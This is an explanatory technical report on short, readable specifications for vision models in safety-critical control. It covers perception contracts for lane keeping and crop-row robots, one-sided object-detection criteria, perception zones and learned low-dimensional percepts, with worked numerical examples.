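# Low-dimensional, intelligible specifications for vision models

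## Why a vision model is hard to specify, and what a short specification looks like

A vision model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a camera image and outputs a few numbers or labels describing the scene. A specification is a statement of what a program must do, precise enough that someone can check the program against it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) lists unit tests, modular design and formal verification as parts of software engineering that depend on specifications, and notes that vision networks come without them. YOLO, which finds objects in images, and LaneNet, which finds lane markings, have no stated bound on how wrong their outputs may be.

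Lane keeping is a good small example. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a simulated electric car that steers by camera. Its neural network, LaneNet, receives a colour image of 512 by 256 pixels, or 393,216 numbers at three colour values per pixel. Two sub-networks of 18 layers each pick out the pixels that belong to lane markings. Further steps fit a curve to each lane, redraw the scene as if from above, and output two numbers: the car's distance d from the lane centre, and the difference ψ between the car's heading and the direction of the lane. The small output that a vision model passes on is called a percept. The controller uses only these two numbers from the vision system, and its rule fits on one line. It sets the steering angle to ψ + arctan(K·d/v), where v is the speed and K a fixed gain,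 but never beyond the steering limit.

The requirement for the car is just as easy to write down. On a straight lane of width W, the middle of the front axle must stay within W/2 of the centre line, which is 2 metres to either side in the simulated car's 4-metre lane. This is a system-level requirement, meaning that it applies to the whole car. It is harder to specify the vision model, which turns 393,216 input numbers into two outputs.

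### Why nobody can define a lane over pixels

A conventional specification of LaneNet would have the form "for every image with property P, the output must have property Q", but nobody knows how to write P. With 256 levels for each colour value, the number of possible images has about 947,000 digits, and nearly all of these images are noise. *CAMUS* (2019), which proposes building specifications with the help of simulators, identifies two obstacles. First, no one can describe which grids of pixel values are sensible images. Second, even for a sensible image, the requirement "detect every pedestrian" presupposes knowing where the pedestrians are, and a procedure that could determine this from the pixels without mistakes would already be the product that the engineers set out to build. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) similarly argues that if we could write down when a picture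 shows a dog, we probably would not need the network.

Defining "pedestrian" through simpler terms like leg, torso, arm and head does not help specify it for a vision model, because a leg is no easier to define over pixels than a pedestrian is. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), an assessment of the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, discusses this example and calls the difficulty the grounding problem.

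In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Seshia, Desai and colleagues judged it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception. But the engineered system around the network can be specified without mentioning pixels. In their example of automatic emergency braking, the car's distance to any obstacle must exceed a minimum Δ whenever the car is moving. The advice to specify the whole system goes back at least to Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which adds that a "likely" specification, inferred from the learned component's behaviour, could suffice for that component.

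That advice leaves a gap, which Seshia and colleagues acknowledged. Large systems are too big to verify in one piece, so engineers have to split them into parts, and each part needs its own requirement. The Berkeley group derived constraints on the network's inputs from the system-level requirement, but these only guided the search for failures and were not a specification of the network. The short specifications covered in this report are attempts to provide one.

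Flat objects of known shape, such as stop signs and runway markings, are an exception to the pixel problem. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) describes a stop sign as eight polygons whose corners are known exactly. No such description exists for a pedestrian or a row of maize. Given the camera's focal length, resolution and pose (its position and orientation), geometry determines which pixels the sign fills, so a program can compute the ideal black-and-white image, and the team can train a pose estimator with a certified error bound. The bound holds only if the sign is fully visible, the pose lies in a limited region where different poses give distinguishable images, and the real image differs from the ideal one by no more than a fixed number of pixels.

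### What proofs of pixel robustness establish

Without P, most researchers who verify neural networks prove local robustness instead. A vision model h is robust at an image p if h(p′) = h(p) for every image p′ with ‖p − p′‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the size of change allowed, usually measured as the largest change in any single pixel value. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) explain in *The CAISAR Platform* that this property is popular because it is well defined for any input, whereas a specification of what a model should compute from images is often impractical or impossible to formulate.

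Verification tools have improved a lot. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks that include an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. But many of the vision tasks are modest. The benchmark for vision transformers, now a common type of network, uses models with two or three layers that classify small images correctly about 60% of the time. Its proposers shrank the models because full-sized ones are hard to verify. Each input value may change by at most 1/255, a single step of brightness.

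Even if the tools for verifying robustness had no limits, a lane-keeping engineer would also need to know whether the network's outputs are correct. Robustness requires only that the network give similar outputs for similar images. A network that places the car 40 centimetres too far to the left in every image may be perfectly robust, and a network that returns the same two numbers for every image certainly is.

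The neighbourhoods are also tiny. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) measured the distances between images of the same digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. Even the closest pairs differed by clearly more than 0.05, the largest change allowed in the 2021 competition. They found that neighbourhoods of the training images cover 0% of the test images. They propose instead to specify the pattern of active and inactive neurons inside the network. One such pattern covers 84% of the test images of the digit 1, and they proved that no input following it gets another label. This is a large gain in coverage, but the specification is less useful to a safety engineer, who cannot tell from a list of neuron states what the picture has to show.

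It is also hard to specify which mistakes matter. Seshia and colleagues observe that some misclassifications are more important than others, and that the significance of an attack on a network is unclear until someone traces its effect on the whole system. Hsieh and colleagues note that a moving vehicle receives a smooth succession of images, so it may tolerate an occasional perception error that would invalidate a proof about the network alone.

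### The closed loop

To trace the effect of an error, we need to model the closed loop, in which the vision model computes a percept from the image, the controller acts on the percept, and the action changes the next image. All later sections use the notation below, which follows Hsieh and colleagues.

| Symbol | Meaning | In lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| x | state of the system | position and heading of the car |
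| e | environment parameters, which change the image but not the true percept | lighting, road surface |
| s(x, e) | image from the camera | 512×256 colour picture |
| h(s(x, e)) | percept | estimated d and ψ |
| g | controller | the steering rule |
| f | dynamics | how the car moves in one time step |
| m*(x) | true percept | actual d and ψ |

One turn of the loop takes the state at time t to the state at time t + 1:

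xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(s(xₜ, e))))

Some parts of the system are much better understood than others. The controller g is a few lines of code and the dynamics f are textbook mechanics, so existing tools can analyse both. The camera function s is nearly impossible to analyse, because nobody can list all the environment parameters or say how each one alters the image. Hsieh and colleagues therefore see no sense in proving anything about s, and assume only that they can draw samples from it. The true percept m*(x) is easy by comparison, because the geometry of the car and lane determines it, and a simulator or an accurate positioning sensor can supply it during testing.

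Replacing the vision model with the true percept would reduce the loop to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(m*(xₜ))), an ordinary problem in control theory. Engineers can then look for an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If the invariant lies within the lane, a car that starts inside it stays safe. The remaining question is how far the percept can deviate from the true one before this argument fails.

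### Three demands on a summary

A short specification can be written as a summary M, which assigns to each state x a set M(x) of permitted percepts. An engineer removes the camera and network from the loop and lets the percept be any member z of M(x), so each state has a possible successor f(x, g(z)) for each z. If every successor of every state in the invariant is also in the invariant, the system with M in it is safe. If the real percept h(s(x, e)) also falls in M(x) for every state x in the invariant and every environment e under consideration, the proof carries over to the real car. Such a summary is a perception contract, and Miao and colleagues call the two conditions correctness and conformance.

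Hsieh and colleagues say that present methods cannot prove full conformance for a network like LaneNet, so they aim for something weaker, a summary M that is safe, intelligible and precise. M is safe if the loop provably avoids the unsafe states when M replaces the camera and network. It is intelligible if human designers can understand how it behaves. It is precise if it is close to the real vision model, which can be checked only statistically, by sampling states and environments and counting how often the percept falls in the set M permits. They acknowledge that a firm claim of intelligibility would need user studies, which they did not carry out, and instead offer a summary that can be stated briefly in English and plotted on a chart.

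These demands conflict, as two extreme summaries show. Both appear in the preprint of *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021).

The first specification permits every percept in every state. Anyone can understand it, and every network conforms to it. But it allows a car one metre left of the centre to receive the percept "one metre right", steer further left and leave the lane, so it can't be used to prove the car safe.

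The second is the model's exact behaviour, where M(x) is the set of percepts that the network produces in state x under the various environments. No specification could be closer to the real model, but writing it down would require including the network itself, along with the camera and the weather, so the engineer would still have an object that she could neither read nor verify.

A specification that demands perfection, so that M(x) contains only the true percept m*(x), fails on precision because a real network hardly ever returns exactly the true value. Such a specification is short, and it is safe whenever the controller is safe with perfect vision.

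Useful summaries lie somewhere between these. Wider permitted sets contain more of the network's actual outputs, but sets that are too wide include an output that steers the car out of the invariant. More precise summaries can also be harder to read. Hsieh and colleagues divided the range of car positions and headings into 40, 80 and then 160 cells, each with its own formula for the permitted percepts. The finer divisions followed the network more closely, but the finest had four times as many formulas to read as the coarsest.

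### The forms a summary takes

An error set is the set of permitted percepts around the true one. It is the form of specification closest to the control problem because it gives the error that the system can tolerate in each state. Engineers compute this tolerance from the controller and the safety requirement.

An error rate sets how often the model may be wrong, such as the share of pedestrians it may miss at 30 metres. It suits models that output labels, because a label is generally right or wrong rather than off by a few centimetres.

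A condition range names the lighting, weather or roads for which the other figures hold.

Concepts, such as "has wheels", let people write requirements about what is in the picture in words that they already use.

The forms combine readily. A tolerance in lane position means little until someone adds whether it applies at night.

### Written requirements in the car industry

Carmakers and their suppliers write requirements for perception systems, but one recent study suggests that they have trouble keeping them accurate. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers between March and June 2025. They use "requirements debt" to mean requirements that have become incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated, and that must be repaired later at greater cost. The most relevant mechanism here is what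 they call semantic drift, in which developers retrain or extend a model and the documented requirement no longer matches what the system does. Another is a validation backlog, in which software updates arrive faster than anyone can recheck them. New sensors add to both, since a camera with a different resolution or field of view invalidates requirements written for the old one.

The study used sixteen interviews, centred on the Swedish automotive industry, so it cannot show how common this is, and it did not measure how much harm the debt does. The mechanism is still plausible, and it affects what a short specification should contain. A limit on lane-position error that follows from the lane width and the steering rule still applies after developers retrain the network. They would have to measure conformance again, though, and refit any part of the summary that was based on the old network's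 typical errors, such as the centres of the permitted sets in Hsieh and colleagues' work.

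## Choosing which quantities to specify

An engineer has to decide which quantities to specify before setting tolerances for them. The usual rule is to specify the controller's inputs. LaneNet passes two numbers to the steering rule, so the specification covers those two, and the network's intermediate results need no requirements.

### The true value plus an error

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, put the rule into an equation. They write the vision model's output as g(x) + v, where g(x) is a low-dimensional function of the state, such as the car's lateral position in its lane, and v is the error. In the notation of the closed loop, where g already stands for the controller, the same equation is

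h(s(x, e)) = m*(x) + v

The percept from any vision model, however bad, can be written as the true percept plus an error v. This error includes the effects of the camera, the network and the weather, so an engineer can design the controller for the true percept and make it robust to errors up to some size. A proof of safety then needs a bound on v, but not a model of how images are formed.

The error bound can differ from state to state. Images blur at high speed, for example, so Geng and colleagues divide the state space into regions and bound the error separately in each.

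An earlier version of the equation appears in Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, who treat the camera and network together as a "virtual sensor" that returns a known linear function of the state plus an error. They are explicit about what they assume. The dynamics are linear and known. The state alone determines the image, at least in the main analysis. And the error changes gradually near the training data: if it grows by at most S per unit of distance from a training state x₀, then

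error at x ≤ error at x₀ + S·‖x − x₀‖

If the error at a training position is 5 centimetres and S = 0.2, the error half a metre away is at most 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 15 centimetres. Dean and colleagues estimate S by sampling densely around each training state, and this bound holds only within the radius they sampled.

This looks circular, because the error is small only while the car stays near the training states, which it does only while the error is small. Dean and colleagues resolve this by designing the controller so that both conditions hold together. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) likewise uses an error bound that applies only inside a given radius, so the controller must keep the system there.

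The image also has to contain enough information to determine the specified quantity. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) allows for perception that gives the same output in two different states, which makes it impossible to recover the true state from the output. If the image is the same for a car one metre left of centre on one road and a car one metre right of centre on another, any network's estimate will be wrong by at least a metre in one of the two cases. More training won't fix this, so the engineer needs to add another sensor or specify a different quantity.

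### Controllers without a readable percept

The rule applies only to systems in which vision passes a few meaningful numbers to control. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands doesn't pass such numbers, so there is no true percept to compare anything with. Engineers can still analyse the control loop by replacing the camera with a perception surrogate, a simpler model of the images it would produce, but the requirement then no longer concerns a percept.

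Some driving systems are harder to classify. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng et al., 2026) uses one such system, SparseDrive, as a test case. SparseDrive detects objects, predicts their movement and plans a path with jointly trained components. An engineer can read the detected objects, but the planner may also depend on learned features that the readable output leaves out. If it does, a bound on the readable output does not bound everything the planner receives.

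### Object detection: half a metre too far or too near

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, which makes v harder to define. Each box has a class label and seven numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for its size and one for its rotation. The length of the list changes from image to image. Subtracting the true list from the reported one requires first matching boxes to objects, and some boxes and objects will have no match.

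The standard measure for a matched pair of boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the region they share divided by the region they cover together. Suppose a car 4.0 metres long is straight ahead, and the detector gets its size and direction right but places it 0.5 metres too far away. The boxes share 3.5 metres of length and together cover 4.5 metres, so the IoU is 3.5/4.5 = 0.78. Placing the car 0.5 metres too near gives the same IoU and the same distance between centres, another common measure. The KITTI driving benchmark counts a car as detected when the IoU exceeds 0.7, so both boxes pass, even though only the one that is too far away overstates the room to brake.

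In *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) propose a one-sided requirement, which they later named Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC). Seen from the automated vehicle, the reported box must cover the whole true box and be no farther away. They check this in two projections. In the camera's view, the outline of the reported box must contain the outline of the true one. Seen from above, the nearest point of the reported box must be no farther from the vehicle than the nearest point of the true box, and the sides of the two boxes that face the vehicle must not cross.

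Neither projection is sufficient alone in this form. A box that is much too far away can still cover the true outline in the camera's view if it is also much too large. The reported box doesn't have to contain the true box in all three dimensions, though, because a vehicle approaching an obstacle would hit the side facing the vehicle. Liao and colleagues argue that when overtaking, the far side matters mostly for efficiency, since it comes into view as the vehicle passes.

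A pass-or-fail test is too coarse for comparing detectors, so the papers also define a score. The 2026 version multiplies the share of the true outline that the reported outline covers by the average of min(1, true distance / reported distance) over three points on the near side. (The 2026 paper prints "max" instead of "min", but that contradicts its statement that the value stops at 1, and the 2022 paper has "min".) If the near end of the car is 10 metres ahead and the detector reports 10.5, the outline shrinks to about 91% of its true area and the distance ratio is about 0.95, which gives a score of 0.86. At 40 metres, the same half-metre error gives a score of 0.96, but a box half a metre too near scores 1 at either distance.

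USC gives every box that meets the requirement a score of 1, so it can't rank those boxes. Liao and colleagues therefore added ego-centric IoU, a graded measure that gives more weight to the parts of the true box nearest the vehicle. Each point's weight is (distance to the box's centre / distance to the point)^α. The table applies all these measures to the car at 10 metres, ignoring its width for ego-centric IoU.

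| Measure | 0.5 m too far | 0.5 m too near |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between centres | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| IoU | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Ego-centric IoU, α = 2 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| USC score | 0.86 | 1 |

### Do one-sided criteria track collisions?

The best evidence for USC comes from closed-loop simulation, in which Liao and colleagues compared detectors' scores with how often the simulated vehicle collided. Mean average precision, the usual accuracy score, had a correlation of 0.699 with the collision rate. The correlation was 0.806 for the nuScenes Detection Score, a broader accuracy score named after a large collection of recorded drives. USC alone was hardly better at 0.814, but the average of USC and the nuScenes score reached 0.925. So the one-sided measure seems to work best as an addition to accuracy. These correlations don't show what score is good enough, so an engineer has to set the passing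 score by other means.

One-sided criteria can change which detector looks best. Liao and colleagues evaluated a system that combines a vehicle's own sensors with roadside sensors at an intersection. With lidar (laser scanning) alone, adding the roadside sensors raised average precision from 57.0% to 67.5% under ordinary overlap, but only from 55.1% to 55.8% under ego-centric IoU. The combined system tended to place boxes slightly too far from the vehicle. With cameras and lidar together, most of the advantage remained under ego-centric IoU.

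The team also added ego-centric IoU to SparseDrive's training objective. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while the nuScenes score dropped by about one point. The collision rate comes from checking planned paths against recorded traffic, which can't react to the vehicle, but the result suggests that a requirement on boxes can be useful even when the planner doesn't depend on boxes alone.

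The 2022 paper notes that a detector could meet the requirement perfectly by placing every box directly in front of the vehicle, but the vehicle would then never move. The paper therefore keeps an accuracy score alongside the requirement.

The requirement applies to each image separately. If a car ahead stays at a constant distance, the detector might report it 1.0 metre too near and, a tenth of a second later, 0.5 metres too near. Both reports meet the requirement, yet together they imply that the gap is opening at 5 metres per second. A planner that relies on this speed might accelerate. If the controller uses speeds, the specification has to include them.

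### Which objects count

No detector finds every object at every distance, and a parked car 200 metres behind the vehicle hardly matters. A specification therefore needs a rule for which objects it covers. Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022) call the covered region a perception zone in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*. A zone is complete if it contains every safety-critical object, and sound if it contains no other objects. They treat completeness as essential, whereas an unsound zone only makes the requirement stricter than necessary.

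The simplest zone is a circle whose radius is the vehicle's stopping distance plus an allowance for vehicle size. At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 3.5 m/s², the radius is about 24 metres. But the vehicle takes 3.4 seconds to stop, and an oncoming car at the same speed covers 34 metres in that time. That car could start 45 metres away, well outside the circle, and still hit the vehicle. The circle also includes nearby cars that are driving away.

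Topan and colleagues compute the zone from how both vehicles can move. Five numbers describe a pair of vehicles: the other vehicle's relative position (two numbers), its relative heading, and the two speeds. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, works backwards from all states in which the vehicles touch to find every state from which some combination of steering and acceleration leads to contact before the automated vehicle stops. The computation is deliberately pessimistic in allowing both vehicles to steer towards the collision, because the zone must not depend on a guess about what either driver will do. It took 228 seconds, after which looking up one object takes 4.5 milliseconds.

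They tested the zone on phantom vehicles (detections of cars that weren't there). Their example requires that no phantom force the vehicle to brake harder than 3.5 m/s². An existing detector produced 4,644 phantoms on nuScenes data. About 300 were inside the circle (the paper's tables differ slightly on the count), and only 35 were inside the computed zone. The more serious problem with using a circle is that it misses 13 of those 35.

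The experiment does not cover missed vehicles, which are the more obvious danger, or pedestrians and cyclists. Topan and colleagues expect the method to extend to them. Completeness also depends on the computation's assumptions that other cars drive no faster than 20 metres per second and that the automated vehicle starts braking within half a second. Topan and colleagues have not tested the zones in a closed loop.

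Other rules shrink the zone by assuming more about behaviour. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), first presented in 2020, derives its zones from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe driving distances. Topan and colleagues object that this approach assumes both cars brake, so it can omit a car that swerves instead. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes a variant in which the automated vehicle stays in its lane, so that a map limits where it can go. *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition* (2023), a follow-up to Topan and colleagues' work, uses a separate zone for each planned manoeuvre. These zones are up to 76% smaller and still complete, but they make the detector's requirement depend on what the planner intends to do, whereas the requirement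 in the 2022 paper was meant to be one that engineers could check without knowing the planner. Metrics based on the planner's reaction to an error depend on the planner entirely.

### Named and learned quantities

So far, a person has chosen every quantity. A training procedure can instead find a few numbers that can be estimated well from the image and that the controller can use. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated car, a simulated quadrotor and a small wheeled robot.

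They begin with DINOv2, a vision model that others had already trained to turn images into general-purpose features. A small network p compresses these features into three numbers for the car and the robot, and five for the quadrotor. At the same time the procedure learns a matrix C that predicts the same numbers from the true state x. Training minimises

‖p(features) − Cx‖ − λ·σ

where σ measures how well someone could work out the state from a sequence of these numbers, and λ sets how much that counts. Without σ, the training could succeed by making both p and C zero, which would match perfectly and tell the controller nothing.

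To bound the error, they next compute the largest mismatch between p(features) and Cx for each calibration image, then fit a polynomial b(x) that lies above these mismatches while staying as low as possible. The fit can leave some outliers above the curve at a penalty, so b(x) is an empirical bound, not a guaranteed one. In the car experiment, a bound based on 50 calibration images held in 91.4% of 500 test states, and one based on 500 images held in 99%.

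The controller uses the error bound b(x) when it plans. In a simulated car park where a dark patch blocks much of the overhead camera's view, it takes the car around the patch because b(x) is larger there. Over 750 runs, the car reached its goal in 98.5% and violated a constraint in 1.6%. A controller that planned as if perception were perfect did so in 6.5%. The wheeled robot avoided the furniture in an office in all three runs. The method's safety proof assumes that b(x) is valid and accounts for the error from approximating the dynamics as linear. The experiments left out the linearization error, so their results support the method, but the full guarantee does not apply to them.

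It is hard to read a specification in these quantities. For the wheeled robot, the first learned number is

−0.184·(x-position) + 0.008·(y-position) − 0.983·(heading)

with positions in metres and heading in radians. The error bound is 0.05 for each of the three numbers, but 0.05 of what? Since the matrix is invertible, we can translate the bound back. In the worst case, a single image leaves the x-position uncertain by 0.19 metres, the y-position by 0.33 metres and the heading by 0.07 radians, or about 4 degrees. An engineer can compare those figures with the width of a doorway. (The controller combines many images, so its own uncertainty can be smaller.)

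The translation works because C is a linear function of position and heading, which already have names. For the simulated car, C is almost exactly a rotation of the same three variables, so the learned numbers contain the information a person would have listed. Leeman and colleagues note that a nonlinear function could replace C, which would make the translation harder. Features with no known relation to the state cannot be translated.

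It is also unclear how much the unnamed quantities contributed. In a separate comparison on a model racing car with 64 lidar readings, Leeman and colleagues used only the car's position and heading as the output. Their method was safe in 100% of runs, compared with 93% for an earlier method. At least in that task, the controller design and the error bound achieved this result with quantities that anyone can read. Learned quantities look more attractive where nobody knows what to measure, but that is also where a reader would find them hardest to check.

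### Questions for a proposed list

The engineers of a farm robot that steers between two rows of maize might propose to specify two quantities, the robot's heading and its distance from the middle of the lane. They could check the list with these questions.

- Does the controller use anything else from the vision model? If the robot slows down whenever the network reports low confidence, confidence belongs on the list.
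- Can a tester obtain the true value? Where plants lean or are missing, people may disagree about where the middle is, and no tolerance can be tighter than that disagreement.
- Does the image contain the answer? At the end of a row the camera may see only bare soil.
- Are errors in both directions equally harmful? With a ditch on the left, they aren't.
- Could a useless model pass? On a test drive where the robot stays near the middle, a network that always reports "centred" has a small error.
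- Does the controller use rates of change? Two position errors within the limit can still produce a large error in sideways speed.
- Will each quantity mean the same thing after retraining? Distance in metres will. The second output of a learned projection probably won't.

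## Deriving the tolerated error from the safety requirement

Engineers who specify the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading must also decide how much error to tolerate in the network's estimate of each. Hsieh and colleagues compute this tolerance from the steering rule, the car's mechanics and the requirement to stay in the lane. If the engineers instead picked a round figure such as 10 centimetres, nobody would know whether it was too strict or too lax. The computed tolerance varies a great deal with the car's position, and in some places it is zero.

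### Why the two contract conditions give safety

The method starts from an invariant I, a set of safe states that the car never leaves when perception is perfect. A perception contract M for I gives a set of percepts M(x) for each state x in I and must satisfy two conditions. Conformance means that the network's percept in state x always falls in M(x), and correctness means that no percept in M(x) takes the car from x out of I.

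These conditions imply safety. If the car's state xₜ is in I, then by conformance the network's output z is in M(xₜ), and by correctness the next state f(xₜ, g(z)) is also in I. So a car that starts in I never leaves it, and because I contains no unsafe state, the car never reaches one.

A solver can check correctness, which involves only the controller and the mechanics, whereas engineers have to sample conformance.

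To find an invariant, control engineers usually define a tracking error V, which is zero when the car is centred and aligned with the lane, and show that V never grows from one step to the next. Hsieh and colleagues mostly use V = √(d² + ψ²), with d in metres and ψ in radians. They also try V = |d|, which is easier to work through by hand.

### One step of the simulated car

The simulated car drives at v = 2.8 m/s, its steering gain is K = 0.45, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. The safety requirement is that the distance from the centre does not grow in one step. We assume that the network's distance estimate is correct and that the steering stays below its limit of 0.61 radians (35°).

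Count d as positive on the side where the car is, and ψ as positive when the car points away from the centre. If the network reports a heading of ψ + Δψ, the steering rule turns the front wheels towards the centre by ψ + Δψ + arctan(K·d/v). The front axle moves in the direction in which the wheels point. Relative to the lane, it therefore approaches the centre at an angle of

(ψ + Δψ + arctan(K·d/v)) − ψ = arctan(K·d/v) + Δψ

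The true heading cancels out. In one step the axle travels 2.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 metres, so the new distance is

d′ = d − 0.28·sin(arctan(K·d/v) + Δψ)

The car moves away from the centre if the angle is negative, so the requirement becomes

Δψ ≥ −arctan(0.45·d/2.8)

The dangerous error is a report that the car points further towards the centre than it does, because the controller then steers back too little. The tolerance for this error is 8.2° at d = 0.9 metres, 2.8° at 0.3 metres, 0.9° at 0.1 metres, and zero at the centre. An error in the other direction makes the car return more sharply, which can break the requirement only within 14 centimetres of the centre, where a single step might carry the car across and further out on the other side.

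If the network also misreads the distance as d̂, the condition becomes Δψ + arctan(K·d̂/v) ≥ 0, so the tolerated error in each quantity depends on the error in the other and can't be given as a single figure. With no heading error, a car 0.9 metres from the centre meets the condition for any reported distance on the correct side, even 1 centimetre. With a heading error of 5° on the dangerous side, the reported distance must be at least 0.54 metres.

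### Computing a contract for the whole lane

The calculation above starts from a network that is right on average. Real networks have biases, and these differ from one part of the lane to another. Hsieh and colleagues therefore divide the range of positions and headings into cells and give each cell a contract of the form

M(x) = { z : ‖z − (A·m*(x) + b)‖ ≤ r }

This is a ball of radius r centred at A·m*(x) + b, an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) of the true percept. A and b come from fitting a linear regression to the network's outputs on labelled images from the cell. If LaneNet places the car 10 centimetres too far left throughout a cell, b shifts the centre by 10 centimetres.

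The radius comes from an optimisation problem. A solver searches all states x in the cell and all percepts z for the z closest to the centre that leads out of the invariant:

r < min ‖z − (A·m*(x) + b)‖, subject to x in the cell and f(x, g(z)) not in I

The solver needs the steering rule and the equations of motion as constraints, with one case for each branch of the controller's code. Its answer is accurate only to within a known margin, so Hsieh and colleagues subtract that margin from r. If no percept leads out of the invariant, the problem has no solution and the contract permits every percept in that cell.

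Only the centre of the ball depends on the network's outputs. A network with widely scattered outputs gets the same radius as one with tightly clustered outputs and the same average, and the scatter later results in low conformance.

Each cell gets the radius that is safe at its most restrictive state. Under the distance requirement, a cell from 0.9 to 1.2 metres gets the radius that is safe at 0.9 metres. A cell that reaches the centre gets a radius of zero, even if errors at its far edge would be harmless.

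The ball is also a crude shape. For the car at 0.9 metres with an unbiased network, the nearest dangerous percept is about 0.14 away, so r is 0.14. That allows a heading error of 0.14 radians (8°), which is close to the true tolerance, but it limits the distance error to 14 centimetres, although the car could tolerate nearly 90. Hsieh and colleagues note that the method works with other norms and with rescaled coordinates, which would allow a better-fitting shape.

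Finally, they insert M into the controller's C code and verify the result with CBMC, a tool that searches C programs for violations of stated properties. This check is useful because code can differ from the formula it implements. For example, the C code uses a different library function for the arctangent in the steering rule to avoid division by zero.

### LaneNet and the middle of the lane

The lane-keeping study by Hsieh and colleagues covered positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre and headings up to 15° either way. They simulated images of roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn, and tested each cell on at least 300 images. Computing the contract took 271 seconds for 40 cells and 1,097 seconds for 160, or about seven seconds per cell.

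On the 160-cell grid, conformance exceeded 90% in several cells. It rose when the tests used only two-lane roads, since the network's outputs vary less when the scenery varies less. But all six conformance maps, one for each combination of three grids and two sets of roads, had a patch of very low values in the middle, where the car is centred and aligned, so the contract seemed to fail where the car is safest.

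In the one-step example, the requirement forbids all outward drift, but near the centre almost any error makes the car drift outwards. At 10 centimetres from the centre, a heading error of 2° breaks the requirement, although it moves the car out by only 5 millimetres. If the error persisted, the car would settle 22 centimetres from the centre, where the steering correction for distance cancels the error. This would leave plenty of room in a 4-metre lane.

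A steady bias has a worse effect on the contract than on the car. With the same 2° bias, the centre of the ball is itself a forbidden percept whenever the car is within 22 centimetres of the middle. No radius can make such a ball safe, so the contract is empty there and conformance is zero by definition. Hsieh and colleagues compare this to control with coarse measurements, which can bring a system near its target but not exactly onto it.

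Where the contract fails depends on which quantity the invariant requires not to grow. When that quantity is the distance alone, conformance drops sharply in a band along the whole centre line, whatever the heading. When it is √(d² + ψ²), the band shrinks to a spot. In the 2021 preprint, Hsieh and colleagues also used the steering command, ψ + arctan(K·d/v). The band then ran diagonally through the states in which the car is off-centre but already pointing back at the right angle. In each case, the contract fails where the quantity is already close to zero, because almost any change there increases it.

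A looser invariant removes the problem. Hsieh and colleagues dropped the rule that V must never grow and required only that it stay at or below 1.27, a barrier that keeps the car well inside the lane. A car 10 centimetres from the centre travels only 28 centimetres in a step, so no percept can take it across the barrier. The contract therefore permits every percept there, and the patch in the middle disappeared.

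Low conformance remained in two corners of the map, where the car is far from the centre and points away from it. Even there, the barrier allows fairly large errors. When the car is 1.2 metres out and points 15° away from the lane direction, the same equations allow a heading error of about 20° if the distance is right. LaneNet's errors in these corners must therefore often be large, and no choice of invariant will make them harmless. The barrier also makes the corners more important, because it allows nonsensical estimates in the middle of the lane, so safety depends on the network being right once the car has drifted towards the edge.

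Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether the contract behaves like the network it replaces. In 50 simulated drives of three seconds, they compared LaneNet with percepts chosen at random, at each step, from those the 40-cell contract permits. The tracking errors were similar on average, and both differed from those of a car with perfect perception. So the contract reproduces LaneNet's typical bias, but an average over short drives is weak evidence about the rare percepts that would take a car off the road.

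### CropFollow between rows of plants

The second study in the 2022 paper concerns CropFollow, a vision system for a small robot that drives between rows of crops. It outputs the same two quantities, but the network, mechanics and surroundings are different. The rows are 0.76 metres apart, so the robot hits the plants if it strays more than 0.38 metres from the middle. It must also keep its heading within 30°, beyond which the network becomes highly inaccurate and the robot may not recover.

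The simulated images came from five fields, with corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. Hsieh and colleagues divided the states into 25, 100 and 400 cells, and computing the contract again took a few seconds per cell. Finer grids gave higher conformance. Conformance was low along the diagonal band, as expected, because the invariant for this robot used the steering command. The corners near the limits of the invariant failed too.

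Finding the same pattern with a different network suggests that the low conformance in the middle comes from the method rather than from LaneNet. But both systems have only two output numbers, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities. With 20 divisions per quantity, a grid for four quantities would need 160,000 cells. Hsieh and colleagues also tried dividing the lane-keeping states into four quadrants and eight levels of V instead of a grid. The number of levels doesn't depend on the number of quantities, and the conformance map looked much the same.

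### Contracts as decision trees

A ball excludes many harmless percepts because it has the wrong shape. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) replace the ball with a decision tree (a set of nested if-then rules) that a learning program and a solver build together.
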